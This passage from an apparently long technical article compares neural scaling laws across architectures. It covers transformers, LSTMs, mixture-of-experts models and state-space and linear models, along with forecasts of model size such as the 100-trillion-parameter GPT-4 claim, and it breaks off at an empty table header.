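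Researchers have recently tried to explain why the task matters so much. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the exponent for training data from two properties of a text collection: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as more of the preceding text is available. Their predictions closely matched experiments with two styles of transformer on two collections. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained transformers on simplified versions of natural language and found that the exponents shifted steadily as the text became simpler.

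Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, also argue that architectural details leave the exponents alone, but for a different reason. They split the loss of a transformer into four parts:

L = a / τ^(1/3) + b / width + c / depth + L₀.

Here τ measures the length of training, width is how many numbers the network holds for each position, depth is the number of layers, and L₀ is the loss that cannot be removed. They trace the exponent of 1/3 to the softmax function, which slows learning when the correct answer is nearly certain. The width term arises because a network stores more concepts than it has numbers to store them in, so the concepts interfere with each other. The depth term arises because many layers do similar work and average out each other's errors. Changes to the data or the architecture should then affect only a, b and c.

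Liu and Gore therefore disagree with Cagnetta and Barkeshli about whether data can change the exponent, but none of them thinks architectural details affect it much. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, describes architecture's weak influence as an empirical observation that current theory only partly explains.

None of this rules out a change of exponent between the LSTM and the transformer. Liu and Gore tested their formula on families of transformers, and Hestness and colleagues did not train a transformer at all. The studies also measure different exponents. A common scaling law has separate terms for parameters and data:

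L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

Hestness and colleagues measured how error falls with data, which corresponds to β. Gundlach and colleagues measured how it falls with compute. If a developer divides compute optimally between N and D, the removable part of the loss falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), which depends on both exponents. An architecture that uses additional parameters better could raise α, and with it the exponent for compute, without changing β.

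The measurements may be too imprecise to decide the matter. Chinchilla, a 2022 scaling study by DeepMind, originally gave a β of 0.28, but Liu and Gore note that a later analysis of its results gave 0.37. The estimate rose by about a third, even though Chinchilla's set of experiments was far larger than Gundlach's. The whole difference between the LSTM and the transformer is about 40% (0.067 against 0.093).

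### Rankings that change with size

Experiments on a wider range of designs suggest that exponents can differ when an architecture is different enough from the standard transformer. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained about 100 models with ten architectures, from about 15 million to 40 billion parameters. They trained every model on the same web text for the same number of steps. The table shows the loss for four of the designs.

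| Architecture | 16–27 million parameters | 210–257 million | 2.2–2.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 2.47 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Evolved Transformer | 2.45 | 1.79 | 1.55 |
| Lightweight convolution | 2.50 | 1.95 | 1.75 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 2.37 | 1.70 | 1.45 |

The Evolved Transformer, designed by an automated search, is slightly ahead of the transformer at the smallest size and behind at the other two. The lightweight convolution, which replaces attention with a weighted sum over nearby positions, is 1% worse than the transformer at the smallest size and 17% worse at the largest. The mixture of softmaxes changes only the final layer of a transformer. It stays 3 to 4% ahead at all three sizes, which is roughly what a change of offset would produce, but it takes nearly twice as many operations at the largest size.

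The Performer scaled especially poorly. It approximates attention so that the number of operations grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. Going from about 220 million to 740 million parameters reduced its loss by only 2.7%, compared with 8.4% for the standard transformer. When Tay and colleagues fitted a line to each design's results against compute, the standard transformer had the steepest slope, and the designs most like it tended to have similar slopes.

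Each slope was fitted to only about five models, and training every size for the same number of steps is not the best use of compute, so the exact slopes are unreliable. Still, the lightweight convolution's growing deficit is too large to dismiss. A laboratory comparing these designs at 20 million parameters would have had almost no reason to prefer one over another.

The loss did not always predict ability either. The largest lightweight convolution and a standard transformer a tenth of its size both had a loss of 1.75, but on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the convolution scored 64.1 and the transformer 74.0. Scaling another design, the MLP-Mixer, from 67 million to 2.9 billion parameters cut its loss from 2.15 to 1.61, but its score on GLUE, an easier set of tests, fell from 65.4 to 57.3. A forecaster could therefore predict a new architecture's loss correctly and still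 be wrong about what the model can do.

### The case for data

Architecture may get credit that belongs to the training text. An experiment from September 2026 tested this by combining model recipes and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. A recipe included the architecture, the training algorithm and their settings. The oldest recipe came from OpenAI's GPT-2 and the newest from OLMo-2, an open model. The oldest collection contained web pages linked from Reddit, and the newest came from a much larger web crawl, filtered by a program trained to recognise useful text.

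The researchers compared models by their average score on ten fairly easy tests, because losses on different datasets are not comparable. At a training compute of 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 and the newer recipes a gain of 3.7. These gains partly overlap, so the newest recipe and data together gave about 15× over the six years (roughly 1.57× per year) rather than 44×, the product of the two.

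Other evidence also favours data. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study with training runs of 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, in which a carefully filtered collection gave a claimed gain of 10×, although most common web collections were within 3× of each other. The Epoch AI essay points to the billions of dollars that laboratories spend on data. It also notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, use fairly similar algorithms. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, which is the essay's best guess, the later model would be about a million times more efficient, and a gain that large is hard to attribute to design changes.

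Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can produce especially large gains. According to the essay, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capability of the larger model BERT with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. But that 3% leaves out the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT depends on. Distillation helps explain why small models keep improving, but it explains less of the progress at the frontier.

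A reproduction of GPT-2 called nanochat matches the original on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. "The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)" divides this 600-fold saving into 8× from better data, the largest factor, 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms and 2.5× from more efficient use of the chips. This division is a rough guess by someone who does not specialize in training language models.

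The 12-fold gain from data and the 352-fold gain from the transformer are compatible because the two experiments cover different changes. The 2026 experiment began with the recipe for GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it left out the switch from LSTMs. It also included a search for the best balance of parameters and data at every level of compute, so no recipe could gain from rebalancing them. Gundlach and colleagues consider the switch and the rebalancing the most important changes. They used the same text for every model, so their experiments could not detect a gain from better data. Both studies covered improvements to the transformer since 2017 and found small gains from them.

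Neither result necessarily holds for the largest models. Small models have little capacity and may benefit more from careful filtering than large ones, which can learn from a lot of mediocre text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on the same pages many times. Some newer architectural features mainly help with long texts or keep large training runs stable, so they would make little difference at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

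### A failed forecast without a new architecture

The rebalancing of parameters and data shows that a forecast from parameter count can fail badly even when the architecture stays the same. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any additional compute into a larger model. Gundlach and colleagues derive from the Kaplan paper that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. The Chinchilla study concluded instead that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate.

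Later researchers traced the difference to mistakes in method. Kaplan and colleagues had drawn their conclusions from small models and left out the embedding parameters, which make up a large share of a small model. They had also used the same warm-up, an initial phase in which the learning rate gradually increases, for training runs of every length.

Gundlach and colleagues use the scaling law from the Chinchilla study to calculate what the old advice cost:

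L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

The second term is the loss due to limited parameters, and the third is the loss due to limited data. The formulas give the following results for GPT-3's training compute, about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

| Division of the compute | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's advice | 507 billion | 101 billion | 2.07 |
| GPT-3 as built | 175 billion | 300 billion | 2.00 |
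| Best division under the formula | 24 billion | 2.1 trillion | 1.95 |

With Kaplan's division, the shortage of data adds 0.34 to the loss and the shortage of parameters adds only 0.04, so a larger model would hardly help. The best division is only approximate. A common rule of thumb from the Chinchilla study, 20 tokens per parameter, gives 51 billion parameters instead of 24 billion, with almost the same predicted loss.

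A forecaster who followed Kaplan's advice would have expected to need 507 billion parameters to reach a loss of 2.07. According to the formula, about 8 billion are enough if the model trains on 560 billion tokens, which takes about one eleventh of the compute. The forecast is about 60 times too high, although both models are ordinary transformers.

The mistake was hard to notice in small experiments. By the formula, the saving from the better division of compute is only 1.1× for a training run of 10¹⁸ FLOP and 1.2× at 10²⁰, but 3.4× at 10²² and about 9× at 2 × 10²³. Ho and colleagues made a similar calculation in 2024 and got 2× to 4× for the leading models of the time. Like a change of exponent, the correction mattered more as developers used more compute, but it fixed a bad estimate of how to divide that compute.

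Meta's LLaMA models show how much less reliably parameter count has since predicted capability. In Epoch AI's table of ECI scores, the scores of the four original models of February 2023 rise steadily with size, from 96.0 at 7 billion parameters to 109.7 at 65 billion. Llama 3-8B, released fourteen months later, scored 116.3 with 8 billion parameters. A line through the original models' scores reaches that level somewhere between 170 and 190 billion. Llama 3-8B is also a dense transformer, with only small design changes, but Meta trained it on far more text.

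The 90% intervals for the two scores overlap, at 101.7 to 114.1 for LLaMA-65B and 108.7 to 119.3 for Llama 3-8B, so the smaller model may not be better. But even a tie would mean that a model with about an eighth of the parameters could do as well.

The Chinchilla formula shows how more text can make up for such a difference in size. It predicts that a model with 65 billion parameters trained on 1.3 trillion tokens has the same loss as one with 8 billion parameters trained on about 20 trillion. The smaller model needs 15 times as much text and nearly twice as much training compute, but it uses only about an eighth as much compute for each token it writes. The formula does not include the quality of the text or any training after the first stage, and either could have contributed to Llama 3's score.

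## Mixture of experts and the forecasts of ever larger models

LLaMA-65B and Llama 3-8B were both dense, so parameter count at least showed how much arithmetic each model did per token. A mixture of experts breaks that link. It replaces the ordinary layer that follows attention in a transformer with many parallel versions of that layer, the experts, and uses only a few of them for any one token. It works in four steps:

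1. A small learned table, the router, turns the token's list of numbers, x, into one score for each expert.
2. A softmax turns the scores into weights p that add up to 1.
3. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest weights and skips the others.
4. The chosen experts process x, and the layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its weight:

output = Σ pᵢ(x) × Eᵢ(x), where the sum covers only the chosen experts.

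Because the weights multiply the outputs, training can adjust the router together with the experts. The router chooses experts separately for each token in each mixture-of-experts layer.

Without a correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. Those experts improve and attract even more tokens, while the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, describe two remedies. The first is a limit on how many tokens each expert accepts from a batch. Tokens over the limit skip the layer and continue through the shortcut connection, which typically happened to fewer than 1% of them. The second is a penalty that the developers add to the loss:

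penalty = α × E × Σ fᵢPᵢ.

Here E is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the average weight the router gives that expert, and α is 0.01. With four experts and perfectly even routing, E × Σ fᵢPᵢ is 4 × (4 × 0.25 × 0.25) = 1. If every token goes to one expert with an average weight of 0.7, the value rises to 4 × 1 × 0.7 = 2.8. Training reduces this value, which pushes the router back towards balance.

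Some newer models balance the load mainly by adjusting the scores. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 896 experts per layer and picks 16 for each token. Two more experts process every token. According to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), the router adds a correction to each expert's score when it picks the 16, but leaves it out when it weights their outputs. Training shifts such corrections after each step in favour of the experts that received too few tokens (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, 2026).

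### Total and active parameters

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists the parameter count of each expert in its open model for Indian languages. The model has 23 mixture-of-experts layers, each with 128 experts of 9,977,856 parameters and one shared expert of 19,955,712 parameters. The router picks six of the 128 experts in each layer.

- Stored in the experts: (128 × 9,977,856 + 19,955,712) × 23 ≈ 29.83 billion
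- Used for one token: (6 × 9,977,856 + 19,955,712) × 23 ≈ 1.84 billion

The rest of the network has 1.92 billion parameters, which brings the total to 31.75 billion. Each token uses all of these except the input embedding table, where it looks up only one row, and this brings the active parameters to 3.31 billion. At two operations per active parameter, the model needs about 6.6 billion operations per token. A dense model with the same total would need 63.5 billion.

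Training compute also depends on the number of active parameters. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) estimate it in *Parameters vs FLOPs* as C ≈ 6 × Nₐ × D, where Nₐ is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model from the Russian company Yandex with 80 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active. Its main training stage covered 17.5 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, almost exactly as much as GPT-3. Using all 80 billion parameters instead would give 8.4 × 10²⁴, about 27 times too much. The total still determines how much memory the model needs, because the chips have to hold every expert.

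Neither count is a reliable guide to capability. Yandex tested its model and five others on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, and MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. All six are base models, which have not had the final training that turns a model into an assistant.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | TriviaQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 35 billion | 3 billion | 71.4% | 81.9% |
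| AliceAI-Foundation | 80 billion | 3 billion | 79.0% | 91.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 106 billion | 12 billion | 83.5% | 60.2% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 120 billion | 12 billion | 89.8% | 84.8% |
| Alice AI LLM | 235 billion | 22 billion | 84.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 89.4% | 80.7% |

The factual scores rise roughly with the total, but the mathematics scores follow neither column. Yandex had added a training stage for reasoning, so its high mathematics score is probably due more to data than to the network's design.

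*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) also links knowledge to total size. It tested how many obscure facts models could recall. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores, compared with 41% for active parameters. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) found that total parameters explained 93% of the variation in overall performance and active parameters 64%. Total parameters and sparsity, the share of the network that stays unused, together explained 98%. Forecasters who once needed only the parameter count therefore need at least two numbers, such as total parameters and sparsity.

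### The first trillion-parameter models

Google's Switch Transformer, published in January 2021, was the first published language model with more than a trillion parameters. It simplified earlier designs by sending each token to a single expert. Fedus and colleagues compared several versions with T5, Google's family of dense transformers. The losses below are for predicting missing text after 500,000 training steps.

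| Model | Parameters | Operations per text | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large (dense) | 0.74 billion | 0.43 trillion | 1.350 |
| Switch-Large | 26 billion | 0.43 trillion | 1.177 |
| T5-XXL (dense) | 11 billion | 6.3 trillion | 1.095 |
| Switch-XXL | 395 billion | 6.3 trillion | 1.008 |
| Switch-C | 1,571 billion | 0.89 trillion | 1.043 |

Switch-C, the largest, had a lower loss than T5-XXL with a seventh of the operations, so the architecture helped, but far less than the parameter count would suggest. A power law fitted to the two dense models predicts a loss of about 0.75 at Switch-C's 1.6 trillion parameters. On the same fit, Switch-C's actual loss corresponds to a dense model with only about 21 billion parameters. A fit to two points is rough, but no plausible slope would raise that 21 billion to 1.6 trillion.

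Switch-C scored 87.7 on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, while Switch-XXL scored 89.6 with a quarter of the parameters. Fedus and colleagues point out that Switch-XXL does far more computation per token. Switch-XXL scored higher than the dense T5-XXL on TriviaQA, 47.5 to 42.9, but lower on the language-understanding tests of SuperGLUE, 87.5 to 89.3. Switch-XXL had trained on only about half as much text as T5-XXL, which may explain its lower SuperGLUE score.

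A few months later, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced WuDao 2.0, another mixture of experts, with 1.75 trillion parameters. Its size got more attention than its results. *Trillions of Parameters*, a review of the year 2021, gives no test score for it and notes that models with at most hundreds of billions of parameters still led the language leaderboards. The review predicts that trillion-parameter models will eventually replace these smaller models.

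### Scaling laws for sparse models

Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, were among the first to replace the single N. At DeepMind, they trained 168 models with up to 512 experts per layer and three methods of routing, and fitted

log L = a log N + b log Ê + c (log N × log Ê) + d.

N is the number of parameters used to process each token, and Ê is the number of experts, adjusted because the benefit levels off when there are very few or very many. For the best routing method, a is −0.082, b is −0.108, c is 0.009 and d is 1.104, with logarithms to base 10.

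Because of the third term, adding experts helps larger models less. The slope of the loss with respect to the number of experts is b + c log N, which is −0.045 for a model that uses 10 million parameters per token but only −0.009 at 100 billion. The formula also gives the size of the dense model that would perform equally well, which Clark and colleagues call the effective parameter count. With 64 experts, a model that uses 5 million parameters per token performs like a dense model of about 38 million, and one that uses 1 billion performs like a dense model of about 3.1 billion. A model that uses 100 billion performs like a dense model of about 150 billion, and the benefit disappears at 937 billion.

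That limit came with a warning. Every model in the study trained on 130 billion tokens, whatever its size, and Clark and colleagues expected the limit to rise with more text. Abnar and colleagues, at Apple, later let the amount of text vary and found no sign that the benefit shrinks as training compute grows. Their formula adds two terms to the usual scaling law:

L = a / N^α + b / D^β + c / (1 − S)^λ + d / ((1 − S)^δ N^γ) + e.

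N is now the total parameter count, and S is the sparsity, the share of experts that a token does not use. For a fixed amount of training compute, as sparsity rose, the best model had more total parameters, fewer active parameters and lower loss. With fewer active parameters, each token takes less compute, so the model can train on more tokens. If memory limits the total size, however, there is a best level of sparsity, because a small model with very few active parameters does too little computation per token.

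Models with a low loss did not always do well on other tasks. At the same loss, sparser models did worse on reading comprehension, which fits Switch-C's weak SQuAD score. Abnar and colleagues suspect that this is because sparser models do less computation per token. When they let models write out their reasoning, mixtures of experts improved more than dense models with a similar number of active parameters.

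Sarkar and colleagues, at Amazon, fitted a newer version of the law to models with up to 79 billion parameters. They define S as the share of parameters that a token does not use, and add G, which measures how finely the developers split the original layer into experts:

L = 8.46 / N^0.105 + 88.3 / D^0.207 + 0.183 / (1 − S)^0.125 + 0.712 / ((1 − S)^0.557 N^0.170 G^0.951) + 0.313.

The table applies the formula to three models that train on 275 billion tokens, with G = 4.

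| Total parameters | Active parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 2 billion | 3.3 × 10²¹ | 1.73 |
| 40 billion | 2 billion | 3.3 × 10²¹ | 1.63 |
| 40 billion | 20 billion | 3.3 × 10²² | 1.55 |

Making the model ten times larger without using more parameters per token lowers the loss by 0.10 with the same training compute. Making it ten times larger and also using ten times as many parameters per token lowers the loss by 0.18, but takes ten times the compute. A forecast based on total parameters would predict the same loss for both larger models, and one based on compute would predict the same loss for the original model and the first larger one. The 0.18 figure is an extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had 2.7 billion active parameters.

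Under this formula, the sparsest model always has the lowest predicted loss for a given number of operations, at least within the range that Sarkar and colleagues tested. Real hardware limits this advantage, because very sparse models spend more of their time moving data between chips. In one example, four servers with five days to train a model could not complete the planned 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP for any design with more than 96% of its parameters inactive. The best design for those servers had a predicted loss 0.031 lower than the sparsest one. The right size for a model therefore depends on the cluster as well as the compute budget.

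It is still unclear whether adding experts ever changes the exponent of a scaling law. Apple's results are close to the constant benefit that Gundlach and colleagues assume. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical study, works out when adding experts mainly changes the constants and leaves the exponents unchanged.

### The 100-trillion-parameter forecast

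The best-known forecast of model size came in August 2021, when Andrew Feldman, the head of the chip company Cerebras, told Wired that "GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters" and would take several years. He cited conversations with OpenAI. Cerebras had just announced hardware that could run networks with 120 trillion parameters (Knight 2021, *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible*), so it had a commercial interest in such models.

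The number spread partly because people compared it with the human brain, which is commonly estimated to have about 100 trillion synapses. But a synapse is a living connection between cells and a parameter is one number in a calculation, so equal counts don't imply equal abilities. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4*, an essay by a blogger who had helped to spread the claim, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, denied it at an online meeting soon afterwards. Charts showing a tiny GPT-3 beside a huge GPT-4 still went viral more than a year later, and two of them had 5 million views in total.

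OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimates it at 1.8 trillion parameters, which would make the forecast of 100 trillion about 56 times too high. But 100 trillion was not an extreme extrapolation at the time. OpenAI's models had grown about 1,500-fold in the two years from GPT-1 to GPT-3, and the forecast implied a further 570-fold increase.

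The forecast also didn't specify the architecture, and a parameter count means little without it. At 20 training tokens per active parameter, the rule of thumb from the Chinchilla study, a dense model with 100 trillion parameters would need 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, nearly 4 million times as much as GPT-3. A mixture of experts with the same total number of parameters, but only 100 billion active, would need 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about four times as much as GPT-3.

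The same ambiguity affects GPT-4. A commenter on the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* assumes that GPT-4 used about an eighth of its parameters for each token. If that and the estimate of 1.8 trillion total parameters are both right, GPT-4 had about 225 billion active parameters, only 1.3 times as many as GPT-3.

### How frontier models shrank and grew again

After GPT-4, the leading models became smaller. In December 2024, Erdil, then at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. Erdil calculated that the largest models would have had close to 10 trillion by then if growth had continued.

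These estimates are based on speed and price. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second for $10 per million tokens, while GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than about 55 tokens per second and cost $30. Combined with a model of how fast chips can run networks of different sizes, these figures suggested that GPT-4o was about an eighth as large as GPT-4. Erdil warned that the estimate of 200 billion parameters could easily be off by a factor of two. Open models provide firmer evidence. Llama 3.3, a dense model with 70 billion parameters, outscored the original GPT-4 on a combined set of benchmarks.

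Erdil attributes the decline to changes in how developers trained and used models, not to a new kind of layer. After ChatGPT, serving users became so expensive that developers could save money by training a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla study would recommend. They also distilled large models into smaller ones, and the Chinchilla results had already shifted compute from parameters to data. Long chains of reasoning made cheap, fast tokens more valuable. Developers could also use compute to generate better training text, which raises the cost of training without making the model larger.

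Erdil did not expect the decline to last, and gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation, due in early 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. Erdil also gave a 60% chance that the largest models would grow less than tenfold over the following three years. A model with 100 trillion parameters was technically possible, but might cost $3,000 per million tokens to use. Erdil guessed that models with 1 to 10 trillion parameters and more reasoning time would be a better choice for most customers.

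The evidence on models since then varies in quality:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | about 40 billion | open model |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | open model |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | – | press report |
| Qwen 3.8 | 3.5 trillion | – | press report |
| Grok 3 and Grok 4 | 3 trillion | – | Elon Musk |
| Grok 5, unreleased | 6 trillion | – | Elon Musk |
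| GPT-5.5 | 1.5 or 9.7 trillion | – | outside estimates |

The figures for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro come from arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026). Those for Kimi and Qwen come from 钛媒体's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*, a Chinese trade-press article from August 2026, which also repeats a rumour that GPT-6 has 10 trillion parameters. 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Musk's figures and adds that a model with 10 trillion parameters was in training in April 2026. Parameter counts have not grown steadily even at Musk's company. Jin's *Она точно лучше Grok 4.5 и может обойти Kimi* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Musk announced a new model with only 2 trillion.

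The two estimates of GPT-5.5's size show how little outsiders know about closed models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* fitted a line to the sizes of 89 open models and their scores on 1,400 factual questions, then used it to estimate the sizes of closed models from their scores. Its estimate for GPT-5.5 was 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis and found that the code had raised the negative scores of small models to zero and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Fixing both problems lowered the estimate to 1.5 trillion. They don't trust that figure either, because small changes in method alter it so much.

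Erdil's first prediction was probably right about the direction. If Musk's figures are correct, Grok 3 and Grok 4, both from 2025, were larger than GPT-4, and OpenAI called GPT-4.5 its largest model yet. But several leading developers don't publish model sizes, so it is impossible to verify that most models of that generation were larger. The second prediction runs until 2028 and seems to be holding so far. Tenfold growth from 3 trillion parameters would mean 30 trillion, and the largest rumoured size is about 10 trillion.

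Among models with published counts of both total parameters and parameters used per token, most of the new growth is in parameters that are not used for any given token. DeepSeek V4 Pro has nine times as many parameters as GPT-3 but uses 49 billion of them per token, while GPT-3 used all 175 billion. Closed models may be different. Another comment on *My picture of the present in AI* includes a guess that Anthropic's Mythos has about 10 trillion parameters and uses perhaps 800 billion per token, based on the memory of the chips it might run on.

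## State-space models and the return of recurrence

State-space models and their relatives replace attention with a new kind of recurrence, whereas a mixture of experts keeps attention and changes the layer that follows it. These recurrent models need far fewer computing resources to process long texts, but so far they have only modestly improved capability for a given amount of training compute.

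### How a state-space layer works

Like an LSTM, a state-space layer reads a text one token at a time and carries a state of fixed size. For each number x in a token's list, the layer keeps a short list h, which it updates and then reads:

new h = A × old h + B × x

output = C × new h.

A sets how much of the old state remains, B how strongly the new input enters the state, and C how the layer reads the state. In S4, an early state-space model, A, B and C are the same for every token. If A is 0.9 and B and C are 1, an input has a weight of 1 when it arrives, 0.9 one token later and 0.81 after two. Because these weights are known in advance, a computer can calculate the outputs for all positions at once.

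Fixed weights make it hard to keep an important word and ignore filler. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, tested this with a task in which a model has to repeat certain tokens scattered at random among irrelevant ones. An S4 layer scored 18.3%. When they let B, C and the rate of forgetting depend on the current token, the score rose to 97.0%. Mamba is built around this change. In the simplest case, its update is

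new h = (1 − g) × old h + g × x,

where the layer computes g, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token. A g near 0 skips the token, and a g near 1 replaces the old state with it.

This is much like an LSTM's gate, except that Mamba's gates depend only on the layer's input and not on its previous output, so the computer can calculate them all beforehand. Every update then has the form h₁ = a₁h₀ + b₁, with a₁ and b₁ already known, and two updates combine into one of the same form:

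h₂ = a₂(a₁h₀ + b₁) + b₂ = (a₂a₁)h₀ + (a₂b₁ + b₂).

A parallel scan combines neighbouring pairs of updates, then pairs of pairs, and so on. For 1,024 tokens, this takes about 20 rounds instead of 1,024 consecutive steps, which removes the main obstacle to training recurrent networks on long texts. Gu and Dao also kept the state in the GPU's small, fast memory, because moving it to and from main memory would have taken longer than the arithmetic.

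Linear attention arrives at a similar design from the other direction. It keeps the queries, keys and values of attention but drops the softmax, and stores everything in one table S of fixed size:

new S = old S + vkᵀ, output = Sq.

Each token adds its value v to the table under its key k, and a later query q that resembles k retrieves roughly that value. As the table fills up, the stored values interfere with each other. Gated linear attention therefore lets old entries fade. Gated DeltaNet also looks up what the table already returns for a new key and writes only the difference between that and the new value. xLSTM, a redesign of the LSTM, also uses such a table. Researchers call models built entirely from such layers linear models, because the computation they need grows in proportion to the length of the text.

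### Memory and speed

As a transformer generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. The table compares the memory this takes in one layer with the size of a Gated DeltaNet layer's state. The figures for the two shorter texts come from *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026), and those for a million tokens are derived from them.

| Tokens in the context | Attention layer | Gated DeltaNet layer |
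|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 16 MiB | 1.05 MiB |
| 32,768 | 128 MiB | 1.05 MiB |
| 1,048,576 | 4,096 MiB | 1.05 MiB |

A model with 32 such attention layers would need 128 GiB for a single conversation of a million tokens. The same number of Gated DeltaNet layers would need 34 MiB.

The difference in speed also depends on prompt length. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, timed xLSTM models and transformers of equal size on one GPU. With short prompts, they were about equally fast. With 16,000-token prompts, xLSTM took 30 to 50% less time to produce its first token. After that, its time per token did not depend on prompt length, and the largest xLSTM generated tokens faster than the smallest transformer.

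### Loss for the same compute

Early comparisons suggested that recurrent models could match transformers with far fewer parameters. Gu and Dao's Mamba, with 2.8 billion parameters, averaged 63.3% on a set of language and common-sense tests. Pythia, a transformer with 6.9 billion parameters trained on the same text, averaged 61.7%. But when Gu and Dao compared the loss of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, Mamba only matched the best transformer recipe they knew of. Part of its lead over Pythia may have come from Pythia being a weak baseline.

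Beck and colleagues made a much larger comparison, with 380 xLSTM runs and 292 transformer runs. The models had between 80 million and 7 billion parameters and trained on up to 2 trillion tokens. At every level of training compute, the best xLSTM had a lower loss than the best transformer.

The exponents were nearly equal. With 22 training tokens per parameter, the loss fell as C^−0.047 for xLSTM and C^−0.050 for the transformer, where C is training compute. xLSTM's advantage is therefore a change of offset. The small difference in exponents, if real, favours the transformer, but would change the ratio of the two losses by less than 3% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues had measured a much larger difference in exponent between the old LSTM and the transformer. The xLSTM result suggests that recurrence alone doesn't cause a worse exponent, although the two studies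 fitted different formulas.

A forecast from parameter count would have stayed accurate through this change of architecture, but a forecast from training compute would have needed correcting. Beck and colleagues plotted loss against parameter count for the best models at each compute budget, and xLSTM models and transformers fell close to a single line. Recurrence takes less arithmetic than attention, so the same budget can train a larger xLSTM, which has a lower loss.

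The comparison is limited because some of the researchers had designed xLSTM, they measured only the loss, and their transformers used full attention in every layer. Merrill and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI instead started from Olmo 3, an existing transformer with 7 billion parameters that limited attention to a window of recent tokens in three quarters of its layers. They replaced those layers with Gated DeltaNet, kept full attention in the rest, and trained the new model on up to 6 trillion tokens.

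This hybrid reached the same loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.5. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it needed 49% fewer tokens, a gain of about 2. The hybrid scored slightly lower on programming after the main training stage (17.1 against 19.6) but caught up after the next stage.

In smaller experiments, Merrill and colleagues found no statistically clear difference between the exponents for the hybrid and the transformer. With the exponent for data fixed at 0.22, the constant B in the data term B/D^0.22 was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. Since (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22) is about 1.8, the transformer needs about 1.8 times as much text to reduce this term to the same value. The projection for total loss is less certain. At 10²² FLOP, the hybrid's predicted loss was 0.04 lower, but the confidence interval for the difference included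 zero.

### What a fixed state loses

A fixed state of s bits can distinguish at most 2^s texts, so a model that depends on it cannot exactly repeat every text longer than s bits. Earlier researchers had proved such limits and found that recurrent models were poor at copying text and at looking up numbers in a phone book.

In practice, the problem appears long before the state is full. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models from scratch at Meta, with 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters, on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of the same web text. One run at the largest size cost about $100,000. Sixteen of the models were transformers, and the other 48 were linear models (Mamba2, gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet).

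In one test, the models read five sentences that each gave a person's birth year, mixed with unrelated Wikipedia text, and then had to recall one of the years. The table shows the results at 8 billion parameters. The transformer has added Canon layers, which are described below.

| Test | Transformer | Best linear model |
|---|---|---|
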